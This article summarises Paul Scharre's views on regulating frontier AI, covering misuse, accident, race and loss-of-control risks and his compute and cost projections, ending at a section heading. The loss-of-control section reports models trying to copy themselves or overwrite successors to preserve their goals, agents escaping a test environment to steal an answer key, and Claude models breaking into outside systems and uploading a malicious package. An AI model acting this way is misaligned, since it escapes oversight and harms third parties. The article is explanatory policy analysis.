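# Paul Scharre on regulating frontier AI and the risks of general-purpose models

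## Scharre's background and the dangers he sees in general-purpose AI

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst who writes about how artificial intelligence affects military power and how governments should regulate the most capable AI models. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and directs its research. He came to the subject as a soldier. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that when his Army Ranger unit found a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007, he expected a technician in a heavy suit to defuse it, but a small robot rolled up to do it instead. He later worked at the Pentagon, where he led the working group that drafted the US military's directive on autonomy in weapons, and left in 2013. His book *Army of None* (2018) deals with autonomous weapons. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) argues that national power in AI depends on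 data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. Both lines of work carry over into his writing on regulation, where he expects complicated machines to fail in use and looks for physical things that a government can count, above all chips.

### Frontier models, compute and weights

Older AI systems typically did one narrow job, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including harmful ones, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scharre's main report on the subject, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the term now refers to more capable models.

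Such a model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, compare the model's output with what it should have been, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error. A single arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute. In *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, an op-ed for TIME, Scharre (2024) writes that training uses tens of thousands of specialized chips running for months. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would complete about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days if they never sat idle.

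Compute matters to these dangers because developers have so far been able to make models more capable by using more of it, without any new scientific ideas. Scharre projects that compute will grow much further. Developers also have trouble predicting which skills a larger model will have, so it can gain dangerous skills they did not intend along with useful ones.

Anyone who has a trained model's weights has the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which leaves it some control over what the model produces. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the open-weight model (Scharre usually writes "open source") and alter it, including its safeguards.

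### Misuse: biological, chemical and cyber weapons

Scharre became known for his work on autonomous weapons, but in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on global risks, he said that they are "not really the scary stuff". He is frightened by biological weapons and the combination of AI and cybersecurity. The interview dates from about late 2025 and appears to be his latest extended statement on advanced AI.

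Scharre's concern about biological weapons starts with the general-purpose nature of AI, since tools that speed up scientific discovery can also help someone develop a weapon. He argues that as models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) become openly available, the capacity for extreme violence spreads to people who never had it. He also worries that AI could help design synthetic pathogens much worse than existing ones. He thinks the catastrophic outcomes are probably unlikely, but adds, "I kind of don't want to find out." He doesn't assign probabilities to these risks or discuss the practical steps between a model's answer and a working weapon, such as getting the material, growing it and spreading it. He says even less about chemical weapons, which he mentions only alongside biological ones in the 2024 report and the op-ed.

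Skeptics focus on those practical steps, arguing that someone can read a correct protocol and still fail to make it work in a laboratory. Their best evidence is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which put 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

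That result counts against the claim that AI already gives laboratory skill to anyone who asks. It does not address the worry about new pathogens, where the user might well be an expert, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old. Anthropic separates the same two issues in its risk thresholds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a step change. A developer's caution about its own product is weaker evidence than a trial, but here it is much more recent.

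In an interview that seems to predate the trial, Scharre responded to findings of this type. He said critics list what a new system cannot do, and six or eight months later another system "totally obliterates that criticism". This is a good reason not to rely on a null result from old models, but it doesn't justify assuming that the next model will succeed, since a beginner with a better-written answer may still lack the manual skill to carry it out.

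Scharre describes cyber weapons in far more detail. Malware has copied itself from machine to machine since the Morris worm of the 1980s. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, could spread to networks with no internet connection, where its makers could no longer control it. Botnets already hijack computers and use their computing power. But malware has lacked the ability to adapt. Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet in many variants, changed only when people wrote a new version. Scharre asks what happens once malware contains a model that can study the network it has reached and rewrite itself. Defenders would then face something like the successive variants of COVID, while power grids and water plants continue to be connected to networks.

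Scharre does not claim to know that attackers would have the advantage. An attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must cover a whole codebase, but an AI system that finds flaws also helps identify the patches, and software written by good AI might have fewer flaws to begin with. He also argues that attackers can tolerate more risk. A criminal can release an unpredictable AI system and accept whatever it does, while a defender has to worry that the same system, running on the company's network, will treat the humans as a security risk and lock them out. He refers listeners to a report by his CNAS colleague Caleb Withers for the fuller case that attackers may benefit.

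### Accidents

Unlike misuse, accidents can cause harm that no one intends. Scharre told TIME that accidents with weaponized AI "will happen" because countries are already building AI into their militaries. He admitted that this is a minority view among national-security officials, who tend to prioritize staying ahead of competitors.

AI systems are brittle, meaning that they perform well in the range of situations their training covered but tend to fail badly outside it. People are also bad at seeing where that range ends. When they see a machine do one task well, they assume it can do similar tasks, as they reasonably would with a person. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre gives the example of early users of self-driving cars, who saw the car stay in its lane, assumed it drove safely, and trusted it until it hit a concrete barrier or a parked fire truck. War makes both problems worse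 because the enemy is trying to create situations that nobody trained for.

Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether the argument still holds for general-purpose models, which cope with novelty much better than older systems. She raised the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged correctly that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. A language model might know enough about the stakes and about nuclear strategy to reach the same judgment. "They might, maybe," Scharre answered, and asked how reliably. Nobody has real data on surprise nuclear attacks to check this against, and a model's explanation of its conclusion may not match what happened inside it. His objection therefore holds even if average performance improves greatly. It would weaken only if someone found a way to measure reliability in situations too rare or too terrible to test.

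He gave a broader version in his June 2023 Foreign Policy essay, *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming*, calling the leading models of the time "not safe" and saying that "no one knows how to reliably make them safe". But most of his detailed writing on accidents concerns weapons. He told TIME that he also worries about industrial accidents, but the profile gives no example of one.

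### Competitive pressure

Scharre has believed for years that rivalry pushes AI systems into use before they are ready. In his 2019 Foreign Affairs essay *Killer Apps*, he wrote that the perception of a race would make everyone rush out unsafe AI, and that this was a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

Scharre's fullest account of how military competition could make AI less safe is his article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He sees a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer makes its rivals less safe, and they respond. If each side fears that the other will field AI first, each has a reason to shorten testing, and both can end up with accident-prone systems that neither wanted. He denies that this is an arms race as scholars use the term, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, above 10 percent a year on one common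 definition. One estimate put US military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

Armed forces are open to this temptation because they already tolerate accidents, which caused nearly 32 percent of US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case is convincing evidence that rushing reduces testing and that reduced testing leads to deaths. It is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry, since the program manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor.

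Scharre says much less about AI companies. He told the Carnegie Council's podcast that they are "racing ahead to spend enormous amounts of money", without working out what this does to safety. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models unsafe, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the original policy as a set of unilateral commitments. A security dilemma makes such commitments hard to keep. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI researchers signed a petition on pacing AI development, and one of them, Leo Gao, called for coordination to slow the race. Despite the competition, Anthropic halted some training after its agents broke into outside systems, as Nolan reported in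 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

The 2021 article draws a comparison with automated trading, which produced sudden market crashes until regulators imposed automatic halts on every trader at once. The comparison fits companies better than armies, because governments can impose such limits on companies in their territory but no authority can impose them on rival states. Scharre told TIME that a lack of coordination, whether through national regulation or treaties, could lead to a dangerous arms race, and that there might one day be systems "simply too dangerous to build or deploy". He said nobody yet knows whether such systems will exist.

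### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. In 2019 Scharre dismissed the popular form of the idea, writing in Foreign Affairs that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. He was less relaxed by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that things he would once have expected in 2040 were already happening, and that it was "kind of bonkers" to doubt that artificial general intelligence could transform society within decades.

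Scharre's argument about AI agents that copy themselves builds on his argument about malware. Software can already copy itself and seize computing power, and language models have occasionally tried to copy themselves elsewhere or overwrite a successor to preserve their goals. In late 2025, the models were not yet good enough at software engineering to succeed, but Scharre told listeners to count on that changing. He wants leading laboratories to show others how they guard against agents that deceive people or copy themselves to outside systems.

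He is more skeptical of outright takeover. He complained that too much writing on superintelligence reaches the point where AI surpasses people and then "magic happens", with no regard for physical constraints. An AI coup would probably require the world to be more networked, and armed forces to be far more automated, than they are today. He finds it easier to imagine an AI system, or a small group using one, gaining control of a corporation or of the flow of information.

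These are short remarks in a conversation of more than two and a half hours, and Scharre does not explain why a model would come to have goals worth preserving or how its developers would notice. The 2024 report's list of harms centers on bias, harmful content, false statements and misuse. By comparison, Scharre has written a book on autonomous weapons, and an essay and a long article on the race to cut corners.

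Scharre remarked in the interview that defense analysts will seriously game out a years-long war with China, but if you tell them about an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory, spreads across the internet and takes down the power grid, they say you watch too many movies. By August 2026, the first part of that scenario had happened. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), in The National Interest, reports that OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into one of the biggest online libraries to steal an answer key.

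Anthropic reported something similar in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four cases, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued, but it found no attempt at concealment.

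Models now largely have the competence they once lacked. In these four cases, they did not show the motive Scharre described. They were pursuing the task their testers had set, but in a place where they should not have been. That looks more like his account of accidents, in which a system operates outside its intended bounds and people are too confident in the safeguards around it. It also fits the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, against treating AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. But knowing that the model had no aims of its own does little to help a company whose system it broke into.

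## How the 2024 report projects computing power and cost

Scharre thinks governments should write rules now for the models of the early 2030s, because lawmaking is slow compared with AI progress. He therefore spends most of his 2024 report calculating how much compute the largest training runs would use over the next 10 to 15 years, and what they would cost, if the trends of the early 2020s continued.

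### Three growth rates

The projection starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Scharre takes his GPT-4 figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The final training run used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $50 million, with a plausible range of $30 million to $90 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at $100 million, which may include earlier runs and experiments. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as the median large model of its time, so the projection follows the largest training run at each date instead of a typical one.

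Scharre then needs three growth rates, expressed as doubling periods. Compute for the largest models was doubling every 7.0 months, according to Epoch AI's data on 47 models from 2015 to 2023. The price-performance of machine-learning chips (computation per dollar) was doubling every 25.2 months. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling every 8.4 months, so the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved in that time. That figure comes from a study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which was unpublished when Scharre used it.

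Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so Scharre derives the growth in cost from the other rates. A developer can get more compute by spending more or by buying chips that calculate more per dollar, and growth in compute is the product of the two. When quantities multiply, their doublings add. The cost doublings per month are therefore the compute doublings minus those that better chips supply:

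1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 1/9.7

Compute doubles every seven months, but the amount of compute a dollar buys grows by only about 21 percent in that time. Developers therefore have to spend about 65 percent more every seven months, which means costs double every 9.7 months.

Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with 2022 methods. It equals training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2022. These two factors double every 7.0 and 8.4 months, so effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months (1/7.0 + 1/8.4 ≈ 1/3.8).

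In the projection, spending doubles 7.4 times by 2028, 72 months after the starting point, and grows about 170-fold from $50 million to $8.6 billion. Chips deliver about 7.3 times as much calculation per dollar. Multiplied together, these increases give roughly 1,250 times GPT-4's compute, which Scharre rounds to 1,000 times for around $10 billion. Algorithms become about 380 times as efficient, which brings effective compute to about 475,000 times GPT-4's. Effective compute passes a million times GPT-4's about four months later.

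Most of the projected growth in compute comes from higher spending. However, the millionfold figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and earlier forecasters had assumed much slower rates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Researchers had measured faster progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, but she thought they got quick feedback there that they would not get when working on something new. Scharre's rate of one doubling every 8.4 months multiplies efficiency by about 2,750 by 2030, compared with about 9 for a doubling every two and a half years. Scharre has better evidence for language models than Cotra had, but he applies a rate measured on existing models to training runs a thousand times larger than GPT-4's.

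### Limits on spending and chips

These trends cannot continue for long. If they did, a single training run would cost $8 trillion by 2036, about a third of the US economy. Scharre assumes that large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff were good enough. He points to Meta, which had capital expenditures of $32 billion in 2022 and had spent $36 billion on metaverse research since 2019. He thinks only major governments have historically been able to spend more than that. At the original growth rate, costs would reach this corporate spending limit in the late 2020s.

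He therefore runs a version in which the doubling period for costs grows by 1.5 months each year, from 9.7 months in 2022 to about 22 months in 2030. After t years, costs have doubled 8 × ln(1 + 1.5t/9.7) times, which gives 6.4 doublings by 2030 instead of 9.9. Scharre calls the 1.5 arbitrary and also tries values from 0.5 to 2.5, which give costs for the largest run in 2030 from $16 billion down to $2 billion.

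He also includes a limit on chip improvement. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated from physics that chips would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom. Scharre assumes that improvement slows gradually over those years, which leaves chips about as good as if progress had stopped abruptly around 2031. The table compares this constrained version with the original trends. Costs are in 2022 dollars, and the other figures are multiples of GPT-4.

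| Year | Cost, trends continue | Compute | Effective compute | Cost, with both limits | Compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 10 | 80 | $220 million | 9 | 60 |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 380 | 50,000 | $1.2 billion | 100 | 20,000 |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 13,000 | 40 million | $4.3 billion | 900 | 3 million |
| 2033 | $600 billion | 500,000 | 25 billion | $12 billion | 4,000 | 200 million |
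| 2036 | $8 trillion | 17 million | 18 trillion | $30 billion | 10,000 | 10 billion |

The limits delay the thousandfold increase by only about two years, from 2028 to 2030, but they matter much more afterwards. Between 2030 and 2036, compute grows about elevenfold in the constrained version. Effective compute grows about 4,000-fold, because Scharre assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate. He acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Researchers who can't get more compute might put more effort into algorithms. But many improvements in algorithms may depend on experiments with ever more compute, in which case that progress would slow too.

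### How uncertain the figures are

Scharre calls his figures projections because they show what would happen if the trends continued, and he doesn't claim that they will. CNAS (2024) was less careful in the headline of its press release, which described AI models as becoming "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". The projected figure is a million times GPT-4's effective compute, which does not measure power in that sense. A model's error on test data falls smoothly as compute grows, but its new skills remain hard to predict. Scharre does not predict the specific abilities of a model with that much effective compute.

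If trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 would cost between $7 billion and $450 billion and use between 4.8 × 10^28 and 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP, based on 95 percent intervals for the growth rates. The projected dates vary less, with compute reaching 10^28 FLOP in 2027 at the fastest rate and 2029 at the slowest, although the date for a $20 billion run ranges from 2027 to 2032.

An error in the starting cost changes every projected cost by the same factor. If GPT-4 actually cost $100 million, every later cost would be twice as high as projected, and every cost milestone would arrive 9.7 months sooner. An error in the growth rate compounds, so if costs double every 7.3 months instead of every 9.7, they would be less than twice as high as projected after two years but nine times as high after eight.

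Scharre reviews a 2022 forecast by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, who used an older estimate that compute doubled every 3.4 months. They calculated that training costs would exceed the entire US economy by May 2027 at the latest, and concluded that the trend could not last and might already be slowing. Later data put the doubling period at about six months. Scharre's own error bands cover mistakes in measuring past growth, but not future changes in the growth rate.

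He also leaves several factors out of the model, two of which could slow growth. First, developers might run short of training data, since language datasets were doubling only every 16.4 months while compute doubled every 7.0. But data doesn't need to grow as fast as compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, so if both grow equally, as Scharre's sources recommend, data has to double only every 14 months. He thinks a hard limit is unlikely, because companies can turn to video, sensors, private records and perhaps AI-generated data. He takes the second factor, engineering, more seriously. Raising the money for 100,000 chips may be easier than connecting them into a cluster that can train one model, and few people know how to build such a cluster.

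Scharre mentions two other factors that could speed up growth but does not model them. If companies earn a lot from AI, they can spend more than his projected limit, and if AI systems help design chips and algorithms, those may improve faster. His spending limits therefore apply to an industry that does not yet fund itself with AI revenue.

### The record to late 2026

Growth has been faster than Scharre assumed on all three measures for which current data exist, though the largest known training runs are smaller than he projected. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, doubling about every 6.6 months. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, though it barely improved until mid-2024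 and then jumped when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived.

Scharre expected the first 10^26 FLOP training run in early 2024, at a cost of about $155 million. He warned that the date would depend on the chips and plans of a handful of companies. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above that threshold is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The delay was a little shorter than it looks, because Scharre dates GPT-4 from the end of its training and Epoch AI dates Grok-3 from its release. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, between the 2.3 × 10^26 that Scharre projected for 2024 and the 7.4 × 10^26 that his growth rate gives for 2025.

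The largest known training run has barely grown since. Epoch AI lists it as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If trends had continued from GPT-4, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and even the slowest growth rate in Scharre's range gives 10^27. The Grok 4 entry may be out of date, since Epoch AI's dashboard now includes a data center twice the size of the largest one on the same list. Companies also keep many training figures secret, so a larger run may well exist.

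There is a similar gap between projected and estimated costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, which cost about ten times as much as GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of dollars. For 2026, Scharre's original trend projects about 31 times GPT-4's cost, or $1.5 billion, and his slowing version projects about 14 times, or $720 million. The slowing version is closer, although Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models.

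Training runs could grow quickly yet remain smaller than Scharre projected partly because he used GPT-4 as his starting point. GPT-4 was so far above the trend that the computing power used to train other models could grow faster than he assumed and still take years to reach his projection. A growth rate averaged since 2020 can also hide a recent pause in the growth of the largest runs.

Lack of money doesn't explain the pause. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle had a capital cost of $35 billion. That is more than Meta's total capital spending in 2022, which Scharre used to set his ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site now has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about twice New Carlisle's, and Meta plans one with 3.7 million by January 2028. At New Carlisle's price per unit of capacity, Meta's site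 would cost about $185 billion, though cheaper chips should reduce that. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. The assumed ceiling of tens of billions of dollars a year now looks too low for companies' total investment.

Scharre's projected costs cover a single final training run, whereas a data center serves customers and experiments for years. In his model, spending is the main limit on such runs. Companies have spent more than he thought likely, but they have put only a small share of it into any one run.

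Chips were scarce for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, the type of chip most used for training, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Developers had been getting some of their growth in computing power from longer runs rather than more chips, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because those of more than about nine months don't make economic sense.

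The hardware for a much larger run now exists. If each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1.5 million of them could complete the 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP of Scharre's 2026 projection in about seven weeks, provided that engineers could make them all work on one model. Transformer's other explanation for the pause, that researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, therefore seems more important now. Epoch AI still expected growth to resume. Its median scenario from May 2025 included a $200 billion training cluster by 2030, on the grounds that AI revenue, which Scharre had left out, was growing about as fast as investment.

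### Compute used after pretraining

Developers train a language model in stages. For years the first stage, pretraining on text, took nearly all of the compute. Post-training then adjusts the model's behavior. In much of the post-training for reasoning models, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and its weights are adjusted to favor successful attempts. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it tends to do better when it can work for longer.

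Training compute can include post-training if the developer counts it, but not the compute spent on answering. If one customer gives a model a few seconds for a problem and another gives the same model an hour, the results may be very different even though the weights are identical. Effective compute is the same in both cases, so a regulator can no longer use it to judge how capable the model can be.

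When a developer discloses too little about an ordinary language model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. In checks on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

Progress in capabilities has sped up in the meantime. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. The largest known training run has hardly grown for most of the period since September 2024.

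Anthropic's models suggest an even weaker link between the size of a training run and the capability of the resulting model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a company statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Another user pointed out that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more.

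Still, 10^26 FLOP is only about five times GPT-4's compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would have grown about 50-fold between 2022 and 2026. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then have at most 250 times GPT-4's effective compute, while Scharre's original trends give about 6,000 times for the same year. Either developers needed much less effective compute than he expected to reach the frontier, or methods have improved faster than Ho and colleagues' rate. Reasoning training makes faster improvement plausible, but these figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

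Scharre anticipated some of this in the 2024 report, writing that developers can improve a model after training through better prompts, step-by-step reasoning or linking several models together. However, his equations have no term for such gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the same criticism of lawmakers, arguing that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft assumes that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. Because of reasoning models, the size of one training run is now a weaker guide to what a developer's model can do. Chips are no less important, since producing long answers for millions of users takes a great deal of compute.

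## How fast capabilities spread, and what chip controls delay

Scharre expects only a few developers to stay at the frontier, because the cost of training the largest models keeps rising. By 2024, universities could no longer afford to compete. If costs grew far enough, perhaps only the United States, China and the European Union could pay them. But better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to match an existing model, so an ability that one company develops at great expense could be affordable for many others a few years later.

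### The falling cost of matching a model

At Scharre's rates, better algorithms halve the cost of matching an older model every 8.4 months, and better chips halve it every 25.2 months. Together they give:

1/8.4 + 1/25.2 = 1/6.3

The cost therefore halves every 6.3 months. A model as good as GPT-4, which cost about $50 million in 2022, would cost about $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. If a frontier model cost $10 billion in 2028, an equivalent one would cost $160 million by 2031 and $10 million by 2033.

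Over five years the cost falls by a factor of about 735, which Scharre rounds to 1,000. The rounding matters little compared with the uncertainty in the rates. His 95 percent interval for algorithmic efficiency runs from a doubling every 5.3 months to a doubling every 13 months, so the five-year fall in cost could be a factor of about 13,000 at the fast end or 130 at the slow end.

The projection also assumes that everyone can get the new chips and learn the new methods. Leading companies were already withholding details of their models in 2024, which Scharre thought might slow the spread of capabilities. But he noted that outside researchers could keep improving algorithms on smaller models, and that some secrets would leak.

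Small developers may gain less from better algorithms than large ones do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much each one contributed. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements that bring larger efficiency gains as developers use more compute, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

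Scharre applies one rate of efficiency improvement at every scale. His figure of $250,000 for 2026 implies that about 4 × 10^23 FLOP can do what took GPT-4 2.1 × 10^25, but a developer working at that small scale may not get the full gain. However, the switch to transformers came years before GPT-4, so we can't use the finding to estimate how fast small developers' efficiency has improved since 2022.

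### Open-weight release

Most users of a capability never have to train a model, because once one developer can afford to train one and is willing to publish the weights, everyone else can download them. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, cost only $600,000 to train.

Scharre gives three examples of how long it took for an open equivalent of a closed model to appear: 35 months for AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), 14 months for GPT-3, and seven months for GPT-3.5. The times got shorter, but three cases this different do not establish a trend, and the last relies on a rough judgment that Meta's Llama 2 performed about as well as GPT-3.5.

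Removing an open model's safeguards has been easy. Researchers quickly disabled Stable Diffusion's content filter and removed the watermark that identified its images. Someone produced an "uncensored" Llama 2 with only 19 hours of further training and posted it online. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes how governments now face the same problem. US officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company showed them classifiers that made the model refuse dangerous requests. That approach cannot secure an open-weight model, because users can train the guardrails away. Leicht suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones so that nobody can easily train the dangerous ones back in, but he does not assume this is possible.

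Scharre acknowledges a case for openness, since academics and start-ups that cannot afford to train a frontier model can study and build on an open one. He says his report doesn't resolve the conflict between widening access and preventing misuse. But he worries that release is irreversible. If a government waits for clear evidence of harm before acting, a dangerous model may by then be on thousands of computers.

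### Developers cut off from newer chips

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with compliant versions of its chips, the A800 and H800, which the government banned a year later. Officials said the performance threshold would stay fixed as chips improved, so Chinese developers would fall further behind every year.

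To estimate the effect of chip controls, Scharre imagines a developer who never gets a better chip than the A100 of 2020 but can buy any number of old chips and use every new algorithm. Because he assumes perfect enforcement, the result is an upper bound on the extra cost of chips. The estimate leaves out the engineering work of linking far more old chips together, which would put the restricted developer at a greater disadvantage.

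The cost penalty of missing chip progress doubles every 25.2 months from 2020, but the developer can wait for better algorithms to cancel it. Algorithms improve three times as fast as chips, so one year of waiting makes up for three years of missed chip progress.

| Year of the frontier model | Frontier cost | Penalty for 2020 chips | Restricted developer's cost | Wait until costs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
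| 2024 | $280 million | 3.7 times | $1 billion | 16 months |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 7 times | $11 billion | 24 months |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 10 times | $36 billion | 28 months |
| 2028 | $8.6 billion | 14 times | $120 billion | 32 months |

This fits Scharre's conclusion that restricted developers could train equivalents of frontier models two to three years after the originals. But the delay grows by four months for every year the freeze lasts and would reach four years by 2032. These delays are for a restricted developer that eventually spends as much as the frontier company did. One with a tenth of the budget would have to wait another 28 months.

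Two of his other figures don't follow from his rates. Scharre writes that algorithms alone would cut the cost of the 2026 model from over $10 billion to around $50 million in four years, and that of the 2028 model from $120 billion to $600 million. Four years at 8.4 months per halving reduce costs about 52-fold, to roughly $200 million and $2.3 billion. His figures need a 200-fold reduction, which matches the 6.3-month rate, but that rate includes better chips that this developer cannot buy. At the 8.4-month rate, costs would take about five years and four months to fall that far. This apparent error makes cheap copies arrive too early, but the estimate of two to three years does not depend on it.

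### DeepSeek and the models that followed

Scharre projected that matching GPT-4 in 2024 would cost $4 million with better chips and algorithms, or $7 million with better algorithms alone. The first good test of this projection came in December 2024, nine months after he published the report, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a GPT-4-level model for $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Like Scharre's estimates, DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek used H800s, which are better chips than Scharre assumed for the restricted developer in his $7 million estimate.

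DeepSeek's announcement set off a fall in technology stocks and an argument about export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek Shows the Limits of US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) suggested that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's low cost is weak evidence for that, because Scharre had projected costs in the same range from general trends, without assuming any boost from scarcity. Scarcity may still have encouraged some of DeepSeek's methods, but nobody can observe what the company would have built with more chips.

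The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* pointed out that developers also use efficiency gains to build the next generation of larger models. Scharre's formula for effective compute works the same way. DeepSeek had matched a model that OpenAI finished training in 2022, which shows that capabilities spread quickly, but not that DeepSeek had caught up with the frontier.

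The lag has since become shorter than Scharre expected. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest public American models, or further behind if the comparison includes models that American companies keep for internal use. Scharre's method gives a two-year delay if the controls are perfectly enforced. In 2024 he worried that Chinese laboratories could avoid the chip controls by downloading American open models, but now developers in other countries download Chinese ones.

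Part of the explanation is that growth in frontier training runs has paused. A run of 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for most of Anthropic's frontier models, does not need the newest hardware. Chinese firms bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s before the ban. If each H800 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 of them could finish such a run in about 97 days, though their slower connections would lengthen this. Old chips become impractical only when the leaders use their advantage to train much larger models.

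Distillation may also have contributed to Chinese progress, though it is hard to say how much. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the expensive work. Scharre's equations leave this out because he assumes the follower must train an equivalent model independently. Leicht expects distillation to become a reason for restricting access to American models, since companies can promise to detect and delay it but not to prevent it.

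### The AI Diffusion Rule and later chip sales

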